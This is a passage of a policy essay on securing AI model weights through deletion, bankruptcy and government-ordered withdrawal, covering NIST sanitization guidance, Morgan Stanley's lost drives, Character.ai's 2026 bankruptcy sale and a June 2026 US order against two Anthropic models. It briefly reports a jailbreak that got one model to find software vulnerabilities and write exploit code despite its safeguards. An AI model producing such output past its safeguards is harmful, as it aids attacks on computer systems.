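The US standards agency NIST publishes the usual guide to doing better. The current edition, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), came out in September 2025 and replaced one from 2014. By NIST's own summary, it now leaves most technical details to other standards, such as the engineering standard IEEE 2883, but gives fuller guidance on cryptographic erasure. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard divide the methods into three groups:

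| Method | What the owner does | What it should defeat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites everything that ordinary commands can reach | Simple recovery through the drive's normal connection | Can miss hidden areas of the drive |
| Purge | Uses the drive's special erase commands, or destroys the encryption key | The best laboratory techniques | Relies on the manufacturer, or on finding every copy of the key |
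| Destroy | Burns, melts or otherwise ruins the drive | The best laboratory techniques | Does not work for rented cloud storage |

Overwriting works poorly on flash drives, the kind with no moving parts, because they contain more space than their users can write to. The drive moves data around to spread the wear and keeps spare cells. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space lets its user write to only 900. The other 124 gigabytes may still hold old data after the user has overwritten the rest. That is enough space for about a quarter of the half-terabyte model in the earlier example, or for all of a small one. Overwriting repeatedly doesn't help much. Some owners used to overwrite a drive as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend purging or destroying it instead.

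Physical destruction has to be thorough. Shooting a hole in a drive leaves readable data on the rest of it, and bending or cutting the drive may do the same. Because drives now store data so densely, Chandramouli and Hibbard would limit shredding and pulverising to the least sensitive data. Incineration still works if it reduces the drive to ash.

Cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted files, is the fastest method and probably the best suited to weights. It typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the files are, and it also makes copies in other buildings unreadable if they depend on the same key. Chips that are already running the model hold unencrypted weights, so the developer has to cut their power too.

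Chandramouli and Hibbard attach two conditions that are easy to break. The owner must have encrypted the data before first writing them to the drive, since switching encryption on later may leave unencrypted data behind. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies that others hold for safekeeping. A developer that has promised to preserve its models will want several backup keys, because losing the only key would accidentally destroy the model. Each backup makes a later deletion harder to complete, so the developer needs to keep a list of its keys as well as its files.

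Cryptographic erasure may be the only option in the cloud, because the developer usually has no access to the physical drives and can't know which ones have held its files. Developers that use rented machines should therefore arrange their encryption and keys before they upload a model. Specialised advice is still scarce. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation by the storage industry association SNIA, lists the IEEE's guidance on wiping cloud and virtual storage as still under development.

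### Proving that the last copy is gone

An owner can produce good evidence that it wiped a particular drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each drive that records the drive's serial number, the method and tool used, how the result was checked, and the name and signature of the person responsible. An inspector can check the serial number against the drive, and may be able to examine the drive or its remains.

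None of this shows that no other copy exists. If a developer has certificates for all 40 copies on its list, but an engineer made a forty-first two years ago and never recorded it, the certificates would look the same. Nothing on the 40 drives would reveal the extra copy either, because copying a file does not change the original. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly note that unless an organisation tracks its drives from the time they arrive, its records show only that it wiped certain drives, not that it wiped all of them.

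The developer can make a hidden copy less likely by limiting the ways to copy the weights. If the weights have been in a central store since training began, and the store logs every export, a complete log with 40 exports is fairly good evidence that there were only 40 copies. It is not proof, since someone may have altered the log or copied the weights from a machine that was running them. A log that begins on the day of retirement is much weaker evidence, because it omits all exports made while the model was in use.

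Outsiders also have to consider that the owner may be lying. A company can wipe drives in front of an inspector and still keep a secret copy. This matters most when a court or government has ordered the deletion and the company does not want to comply.

### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

The US bank Morgan Stanley made many mistakes when disposing of ordinary customer data. In 2016, its wealth management business closed two data centres, in New York State and Ohio, and hired a moving company to remove the equipment and destroy the data. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), the moving company had no experience of destroying data. The movers were supposed to pass the equipment to a specialist firm, which would wipe it and record each item in a database.

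Early in the job, the moving company stopped using the specialist and began selling the unwiped equipment to another firm, which believed it had already been wiped. The moving company handled about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but they included 53 storage arrays with about 1,000 hard drives.

The paperwork should have alerted the bank. The second firm's certificates stated only that it had taken possession of the equipment and assumed the risk of loss. The moving company forwarded them as certificates of destruction, and nobody at the bank read them. The bank also had direct access to the specialist's database, but nobody was monitoring it when the entries stopped. The bank kept paying the moving company for wiping that no one was doing.

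Morgan Stanley learned of the problem in October 2017, nearly a year after the job ended, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of the drives in an online auction and could read the bank's data. In 2021 the bank recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which contained at least 140,000 pieces of personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC published its findings in September 2022. InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley hit with $35 million SEC fine over data security* (2022) includes the bank's statement that it had not detected any unauthorised access to clients' information or misuse of it, but the bank had no way to observe what anyone did with the missing drives.

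A storage array splits each file across many drives, so a buyer who gets one drive from it usually gets only fragments. The bank's own rules required the drives of an array to be transported separately or by secure transport. But the movers took whole shelves with the drives in place, and the second firm resold them that way. A frontier model's weights might well be spread over an array in the same way, so a thief who took the whole shelf could have the model.

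The bank had even weaker evidence about its backup tapes. It believed that 8,000 of them had gone to an incinerator, but its only support was an email that the second firm sent about 18 months after the event, with a lot number that did not match. On another job, the moving company did provide a certificate for 61 servers containing 244 drives, but the serial numbers differed from the bank's records. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had recorded different ones. By then the drives no longer existed, so the bank needed the manufacturers' help to settle the question.

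The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the bank $60 million in October 2020 for poor supervision of its contractors and for not keeping a proper inventory of the customer data on the old hardware (OCC, 2020). In 2022, the bank settled with the SEC for $35 million without admitting or denying the findings. In a separate settlement, in which the bank denied wrongdoing, customers were to receive at least two years of fraud insurance and could claim up to $10,000 in expenses, according to S&P Global.

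Morgan Stanley was solvent, closely regulated and under no pressure to close the data centres quickly. Its search was also easier than an AI developer's would be, because it was looking for physical objects with serial numbers, while an extra copy of a model can be on any drive.

Most of the missing equipment would have been harmless if the bank had encrypted it from the start. The bank had devices in its branches that could encrypt their contents, but it left the feature off until 2018. Even then, because of a manufacturer's flaw, the feature protected only newly written data. When the bank later checked its records, it could not find 42 of these devices, all of which might have held unencrypted customer information. If everything on them had been encrypted, the bank could have made the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without knowing where the devices were.

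## What happens to the weights when an AI company fails?

Morgan Stanley lost track of its drives while it was solvent. A developer that runs out of money has just as many copies of its weights to track and fewer people to track them. No frontier developer has gone bankrupt. The closest example is Character.ai, a US company whose users chat with invented characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is selling its AI models with the rest of the business.

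### Before the filing

Character.ai never earned enough to cover its costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises press reports of what the chief executive told the court. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By 2026 it had cut the computing bill to about $7 million a month, but in August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Many employees had quit because they doubted that it would survive. The company also blamed its legal bills, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company called its business unsustainable even without them.

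At this stage the company's managers legally control the weights, but in practice whoever administers the storage and the encryption keys controls them. Security engineers can usually find other work, so some will probably leave early, and a company short of cash may not replace them. RAND's SL3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive access, which is hard to arrange when only one approver is left. Former employees' passwords may keep working because the person who cancelled passwords has already left. If the last employee with the keys leaves without handing them over, nobody can read the weights, and the creditors lose an asset.

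Next, the company falls behind on payments to its suppliers. Its cloud provider holds the disks and often runs the service that stores the encryption keys, and cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer who doesn't pay. A suspended developer can't serve the model, read its access logs, cancel a stolen password or delete a copy. A large provider will probably still guard the files competently. The developer's own monitoring is more likely to lapse, because outside firms often supply it by subscription and may stop when they aren't paid, and the developer may have no staff left to notice.

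Lenders may also have a claim on the weights. A secured lender's contract lets it take specified property, called collateral, if the borrower doesn't repay. If a lender takes a copy of the weights, two organisations have to protect them, and the lender has probably never protected model weights before.

### What the court changes

US law offers a failing company two main procedures, Chapter 11 and Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code. Chapter 11 is meant for reorganisation, in which the company keeps operating and agrees a plan to repay its creditors over time. A company can also use it to sell itself, as Character.ai is doing. Chapter 7 is for liquidation, in which a trustee takes over the company's assets, turns them into cash and pays the creditors, according to U.S. Courts.

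Filing under either chapter starts the automatic stay, a temporary ban on collecting old debts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual* explains that the stay covers any act to take possession of the company's property, so a lender can't seize the weights without the court's permission. Creditors who already hold such property have to hand it over, according to *Introduction to the Business Bankruptcy System*, a legal textbook chapter. That ought to include a cloud provider holding the company's files. But the company may need a court order to get its files back, because the Supreme Court decided in *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021) that merely keeping property one already holds does not violate the stay's ban on taking control of it.

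In Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a company's managers normally stay in charge, so the same people usually still control access to the weights after the filing. The law calls the company a debtor in possession and gives it most of a trustee's powers and duties. According to U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, the court orders the appointment of a separate trustee in only a small number of cases, for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement. The managers must account for the company's property and file regular reports, which an official called the U.S. trustee monitors. These reports cover what the company owns and what that property is worth, but the court does not normally need to know how many copies of a file exist.

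Chapter 7 is more dangerous for weights. The business usually stops, most employees lose their jobs, and a trustee, typically a lawyer or accountant in private practice, takes legal control at once. Gaining practical control takes longer because the trustee has to learn that the weights exist, find out where they are, and get the passwords from former employees. In the meantime, the files may be unmonitored. Character.ai warned that its platform would shut down completely if no buyer appeared, according to Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026).

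### Who pays for security

The people running a bankrupt company owe their main duty to its creditors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), the two central aims of US bankruptcy law are to give the debtor a fresh start and to maximize the total return to creditors. Keeping dangerous model weights away from criminals matters only to the extent that it serves one of those aims or another law requires it.

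Spending on security often benefits the creditors. The Bankruptcy Code ranks the necessary costs of preserving a company's property after it files for bankruptcy ahead of its ordinary unpaid bills. The wages of the remaining security engineers should qualify. A secured lender still has first claim on its collateral, but a trustee can charge the lender for protecting that collateral, up to the amount the lender benefits.

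A claim's high rank doesn't guarantee that the company has cash to pay it. Justia's *Cash Collateral, Adequate Protection, and Operating Capital in Chapter 11* explains that a company can't spend cash that is a lender's collateral without the lender's consent or the court's authorisation. Lenders usually consent to a budget, so in practice that budget needs to cover the security team. A company can borrow more with the court's approval, but *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, warns that AI companies may struggle to do this if it is unclear which assets they own and can pledge.

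Creditors and the public can have different interests in securing a model, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model would sell for $30 million at auction, a leak would make it worthless to buyers, and $1 million of security would cut the chance of a leak before the sale from 12 percent to 2 percent. The security would save the creditors $3 million on average, so a trustee should buy it. If the model would sell for only $5 million, the same security would save them $500,000 on average, which is less than it costs. Neither calculation includes the damage a thief could do with the model.

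A trustee can also abandon an asset. The bankruptcy publication DailyDAC notes that a trustee will probably abandon collateral worth less than the debts secured on it plus the cost of selling it. Abandoned weights would go back to a company with no staff, or to a lender that may not want them.

The Supreme Court has limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property when doing so endangers the public. *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986) concerned a bankrupt company that had stored contaminated waste oil at sites in New York and New Jersey. When the trustee abandoned the New York site, he removed its round-the-clock guards and shut down its fire-suppression system. The Court held, five to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.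 Leaving a model unguarded is fairly similar, but a government would have to point to a law that treats the model as a hazard. A judge would also recognise the danger of leaking oil more easily than that of an encrypted file.

### Inspecting and selling the weights

A company in Chapter 11 needs the court's approval for any sale outside its ordinary business, called a 363 sale after section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. The company often first signs a deal with an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. The winner can receive the assets "free and clear", so lenders and other claimants seek payment from the sale money and can't pursue the assets.

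By the dates in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.ai expects to complete its sales around 31 December, 80 days after it filed. It signed an agreement with Disney as stalking horse bidder the day after filing, and the court approved the bidding rules on 4 November. Bids were due on 24 November, and the auction was set for 1 December. A quick sale helps security because the weights spend less time with an owner that can't afford to look after them.

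*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.ai's platform, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

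The models in this sale are probably not very attractive to a thief. Character.ai had stopped developing its own models from scratch and instead further trained open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. A frontier developer's weights would be a more attractive target. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by the US law firm Spencer Fane, suggests that a trained model may be the most valuable thing a failed AI company owns, but it also describes legal doubts that could lower the price. Courts have not settled whether a model remains lawful to use after its training-data licences end, and a sale order does not protect a buyer from copyright claims over the buyer's own later use. If the price is lower, there is less reason to spend money on protecting the weights.

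Bidders want to inspect what they are buying, and each inspection could create another copy of the weights. A seller can let them test how good the model is by sending it questions over a controlled connection, without moving the weights. A bidder who wants to check the files directly could do so on the seller's machines under supervision, but someone has to run those machines and supervise. A desperate seller may find it easier to send the files with a confidentiality agreement. If five bidders receive them, the four who lose the auction should delete their copies, but the seller has no good way to check that they did.

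A failed AI company's office records are a less obvious security risk. In August 2026, Google won an auction for the internal data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines with a bid of $10 million, and the AI company Mercor was the reserve bidder at $7.5 million. *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* (Lowenthal and Black, 2026) lists years of emails, chat messages and spreadsheets among the data. An AI developer's archive would be more sensitive, because it would probably describe the architecture and training of the developer's models and might contain passwords that still work. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that time pressure tempts sellers to hand over an archive that nobody has reviewed. Its concern is privileged legal advice and other companies' trade secrets, but the same haste could also expose passwords.

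Selling weights means copying them to the buyer and then deleting the seller's copies. Once the buyer has its copy and has changed the keys, the estate (everything the bankrupt company owned) should delete its own. Nobody is likely to want this job. The buyer controls the business, the estate still controls whatever it did not sell, and the engineers who knew where the copies were may work for neither. The estate may also have to preserve some versions as evidence if people are suing over what the model told them, as Character.ai's users and their families have done.

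Finally, leased servers go back to their owners, who want to rent them out again. If the company encrypted the weights and still controls the keys, nobody else can read the weights left on the disks. If not, someone has to wipe every machine before it is returned, at a time when the company may have no technicians and the owner is charging for each extra week.

A company may also fail while holding another developer's model. Hosting companies usually run closed weights under a non-exclusive licence, and Chafetz and colleagues note that courts generally don't let such a copyright licence pass to a new owner without consent. If a host failed, the developer should therefore be able to stop a buyer from taking over its model, but it would still need to know which of the host's disks the model was on.

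### What happens to security promises

Before Character.ai failed, its privacy policy told users "we do not sell personal information", according to a statement by California's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). By late November, the company had a $10 million deal to sell its platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The company replies that it is selling a working service, and that users' data moves with it so they can keep their accounts.

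Forty-two attorneys general objected. The court had already ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the ombudsman's review extends to sales of AI-related assets. Under the terms announced after the auction, the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. It has also said it will maintain Character.ai's privacy and safety standards. The objections may well have contributed to both outcomes.

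Security promises are weaker than privacy promises in bankruptcy. A developer can ask the court for permission to abandon a contract that obliges it to guard or delete a customer's version of a model. The customer then has a claim for damages, which usually ranks with the developer's unpaid bills. A voluntary pledge to meet a certain security level may not be a contract, and it binds a buyer only if the buyer agrees or the court makes it a condition of the sale. Anthropic has pledged to preserve its models for at least the company's lifetime, which leaves open what a buyer or trustee should do afterwards. No official has the job of telling the judge about the security of weights, as one does for privacy, so someone else would have to raise it in court.

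### Foreign buyers

The highest bidder for a frontier model might be foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews purchases that would give a foreign buyer control of a US business, including purchases out of bankruptcy. It also reviews some smaller investments in companies that handle sensitive technology or data. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one on its advice.

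A full review is slow by bankruptcy standards. The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide, so a hard case can take 105 days. Character.ai planned to complete its sale about a month after the auction. A failing company that loses $8 million a month would lose about $28 million over 105 days, so its creditors may be better off with a lower domestic bid. As a side effect, the delay helps keep weights in the country.

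The 2012 auction of A123 Systems, a Massachusetts battery maker, is the best-known precedent for a contested sale. The company had received a federal grant of about $249 million and did work for the US military. It went bankrupt in October 2012. Two months later, the US arm of Wanxiang, a large Chinese maker of car parts, won most of the company at auction for about $257 million, beating the American firm Johnson Controls. Members of Congress and a group that included retired military officers objected that technology with military uses, developed partly with public money, would go to China. A123 had sold its government business, including its military contracts, separately to an American company, Navitas Systems, for $2.25 million. CFIUS cleared the Wanxiang purchase in January 2013.

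The A123 compromise would not work well for a frontier model. A company can sell its military contracts and the staff who work on them separately, but a model's ability to break into computers is in the same weights as its ability to write ordinary software. The seller would have to train the dangerous ability out of the version it sold, and a buyer with the weights might be able to train it back in.

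CFIUS can also review a completed deal that nobody reported to it and force the buyer to sell. This remedy works better for a factory than for an AI company, because a buyer who has to sell an AI company after six months could comply fully and still have a copy of its weights overseas.

Export controls apply earlier, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. They could therefore cover a bidder's inspection of the weights or a licensing deal that CFIUS might not review. But the controls on weights have been unstable. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department can still require a licence for a particular export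 by notifying the exporter, if it hears about the sale in time.

Officials may also have trouble finding out who is buying. Smirks and Pangs was formed the day before Character.ai selected it as a bidder, and the attorneys general complained that its owners and financing were undisclosed. It later emerged that the company belongs to a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Its ownership was still obscure a week before the auction, as a real front company would want, though nobody has suggested that this buyer is a front for a foreign government.

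### AI companies that failed or were hollowed out

None of the AI bankruptcies from 2024 to 2026 is known to have involved frontier weights. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) reported "virtually no" bankruptcy cases that offered guidance on AI assets. The best-known case before Character.ai was Builder.ai, which sold software supposedly written by its AI before going bankrupt in 2025. If human programmers did much of the work, as alleged, the company may have had few weights worth stealing.

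Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, nearly failed in 2024. It struggled to pay for its computing, its chief executive resigned in March, and new investors rescued it in June. The company had already published the weights of its best-known models, so a thief would have gained little by stealing weights during the crisis.

More commonly, a large company hires the people it wants from an AI company and pays to license the technology, leaving the rest of the business behind. Google did this with Character.ai in August 2024. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes the deal as an unusual way of "acquiring" a company. The founders left for Google, and the remaining company filed for bankruptcy 26 months later. In July 2025, Google made a similar deal with Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and within days another company bought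 what was left.

Inflection AI came closest to leaving frontier weights in a company that had lost most of its staff. On 7 March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then one of the world's best. Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders and several of their colleagues, and most of the staff followed. Inflection had not failed financially, since it kept operating under new management and had money from Microsoft. But for a time it was responsible for a near-frontier model without most of its experts. No theft from the company is publicly known.

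### Staff who took files

AI employees do sometimes take files when they move to another job. The clearest cases ended in guilty pleas or a conviction:

| Employee | What he took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Confidential files on self-driving cars, before leaving in 2016 | Pleaded guilty to one count in 2020; sentenced to 18 months; pardoned in January 2021 |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Material from Apple's self-driving car project, before a planned move to a Chinese company in 2018 | Pleaded guilty in 2022 |
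| Linwei Ding, Google | More than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and data centres, copied in 2022 and 2023 | A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026 |

Other cases involve unproven accusations. In August 2025, the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. A judge temporarily restricted what he could do, but that order was not a finding that he took anything. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 and allowed xAI to amend it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told a court that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Apple says it could not find any confidential OpenAI information.

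None of these cases is known to have involved the weights of a frontier language model, and all of them happened at companies that were not failing and had plenty of money for security. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and Google did not discover the full extent until December 2023. According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents of files into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded the results as PDFs. This method works for documents but not for terabytes of numbers, so the case is better evidence about the theft of know-how than about the theft of weights.

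A collapse would add to the danger mainly because everyone leaves at once. Suppose one departing employee in 500 takes something valuable. A company that loses 50 people a year should expect one such theft in a decade. If it lays off 400 people in a month, it should expect 0.8 thefts in that month, while fewer people are watching. Those 400 may also be angrier than people who resigned for a better job. But a laid-off AI engineer can usually find well-paid work, unlike the unpaid nuclear workers of the former Soviet Union. Stealing would put that career at risk.

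### Reasons to expect an orderly sale

The creditors of a frontier developer would have a strong reason to protect its best model. A buyer pays for weights because competitors don't have them, so a leak before the sale could greatly lower the price. Lenders who would otherwise not want to pay for guards may agree to do so if the weights are their collateral.

But some buyers will also pay for non-exclusive licences. Google's 2024 licence to Character.ai's technology was non-exclusive, and so is the licence Disney has offered to buy for $20 million, which is nearly as much as the cash in the winning bid for the whole platform. If an estate can earn more by selling several licences that include the weights, its creditors benefit when more copies are made, and each licensee then has to protect its own copy.

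A large developer is also more likely to find a buyer than to close. Its staff, customers and computing contracts are worth more together than apart, and its cloud partners may already own part of it. Richer companies have bought AI developers that spend heavily, as SpaceX did with xAI in February 2026. A purchase before bankruptcy would avoid most of the steps described above, since the security team could stay in place.

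This reassurance is weakest in a general collapse of AI investment. Likely buyers would also be short of money, several developers might be for sale at once, and the price of each model could fall below the cost of guarding it properly. A developer could prepare for this by setting aside money for custody while still solvent.

Even a successful sale may leave dangerous files behind. A buyer wants the current model and perhaps its immediate predecessor. It has little use for old checkpoints or for test versions that the developer trained to be harmful, and it may not want the legal risk of owning them. Because these files would fetch nothing at auction, creditors would gain nothing from protecting them, even though a test version could be the most dangerous file the company has.

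## What happens to the weights when a government orders a model off?

A government can order a model off even when its developer is solvent, fully staffed and making money from it. It can order the developer to stop offering the model, stop developing it, or destroy it, and each order leaves the weights in a different state.

| Order | What the developer must do | What happens to the weights | Example |
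|---|---|---|---|
| Stop offering | Cut off some or all users | They stay intact, usually ready to run again | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Stop developing | End training or research | Unfinished versions sit idle, but finished models may stay in service | Proposed international halts |
| Destroy | Delete the model | None should remain, if the developer finds every copy | US Federal Trade Commission orders |

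An order to stop offering a model cuts off customers, as retirement does, but the timing is much worse for security. A planned retirement comes with notice and usually happens after free models have caught up, whereas an order can take effect within hours, on a model released the same week. The developer then has no time to list its copies of the weights or withdraw old permissions, and the model is near its peak value to a thief. The developer also hopes to bring the model back soon, so it has good reason to keep the weights where it can restart the model quickly.

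### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this that Thursday, according to press reports recounted by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

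On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed in service.

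A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. But the White House adviser David Sacks said officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he had refused. Other officials said they had spent hours asking. Even on the government's account, Anthropic had at most a day or so to prepare. The government also intended to take the models offline; this was not a side effect of the letter's broad wording. When Amodei realised what the letter would mean in practice and called Lutnick that night, Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

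### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. He relied on one legal power that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that lets it require a licence when an export might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country.

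Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards by wording requests cleverly. A jailbreak doesn't give anyone the model's weights, although "diversion" and "dissemination" would both be natural words for stealing them. The jailbreak may not have been very serious, since other models that Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration.

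*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one unnamed source and Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

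If the suspicion was correct, the effect of the shutdown depended on what "access" meant. A group with a stolen password could have queried the model, and perhaps trained its own model on the answers, until Anthropic switched it off on 12 June, whereas a group with the weights could have kept using it. The lawyer Katherine Forrest makes the general point in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) that orders issued after a release may fail if other people already know the weights. Nobody has publicly alleged that anyone stole this model's weights.

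Insurance Journal reported that Washington was also worried more broadly about adversaries stealing weights and about insiders at AI companies, and that Senator Jim Banks had just asked the administration to consider how to protect weights from China. Theft of Fable 5's weights would have been much worse than the jailbreak, because the model relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Classifiers run alongside the model and are not part of its weights, so a thief would have got the model without them.

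### What the order covered

Published accounts of the letter describe restrictions on where the models could go and who could have them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which discusses the published text, says the letter restricted "sending or taking" the model outside the United States and "release of the model" to a foreign national. The accounts mention no instruction about how to store the weights, and no requirement to count the copies, encrypt them or report who had opened them. Anthropic could have complied fully while leaving every copy on the same servers, accessible to the same American engineers.

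The order could also have made it harder to consolidate copies of the weights. Anthropic sells its models through several large cloud companies. If any of them held copies in data centres abroad, moving a copy from one foreign country to another would have required a licence, but moving one within the United States would not, as long as no foreign employee handled it.

The order covered foreign employees. US export rules generally treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident as a foreign person, so engineers with green cards could keep working on the models, but those on temporary work visas could not. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* notes that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Anthropic has not published how many lost access or whether any of them looked after the weights.

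The legal case for excluding employees was stronger than the case for cutting off customers. A customer who sends a prompt never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of software is not an export. An employee who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, as the Harvard Law Review concludes. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the weights were the best fit for export controls, but warned that controlling them might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

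His warning applies to security staff too. Suppose 20 people guard the weights in round-the-clock shifts, and six are foreign nationals. If those six have to stop work at 90 minutes' notice, the other 14 must each work 43 percent more hours, or some shifts will be understaffed. Someone who only reads access logs could probably keep working, because the logs do not expose the weights, but someone who holds the encryption keys might have to stop. A cautious legal department would probably exclude both until it had time to work this out.

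A government that wants to keep foreign staff away from a model could avoid most of this by exempting named security staff from the start. The Commerce Department issued a wider exemption, but only two weeks later.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within days. According to Axios, the government's testing centre CAISI and the National Security Agency found the company's first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The return then happened in two steps.

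On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could therefore work on the shared model as Mythos 5 but not as Fable 5.

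On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after switching the models off.

The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

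- early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry

None of the four covers how Anthropic should store weights, although the industry standard might eventually do so. The new classifier makes no difference to someone who steals the weights, for the same reason that the old ones make none.

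No theft is known from those 19 days. That is mildly reassuring, but the circumstances were about as favourable as they could be for an ordered withdrawal. Anthropic kept its revenue from every other model, employed a large security staff and expected the order to be short. If the government ordered a small developer to withdraw its only successful product for six months, the company might run out of money. Its weights would then end up in bankruptcy, even though the order was meant to keep the model out of the wrong hands.

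More such orders may well follow. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June to overturn this order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and some members of Congress wrote to the department about the action's wider consequences (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Even if a court rejected controls on remote access, it might leave controls on the weights themselves in place.

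### OpenAI's pause in September

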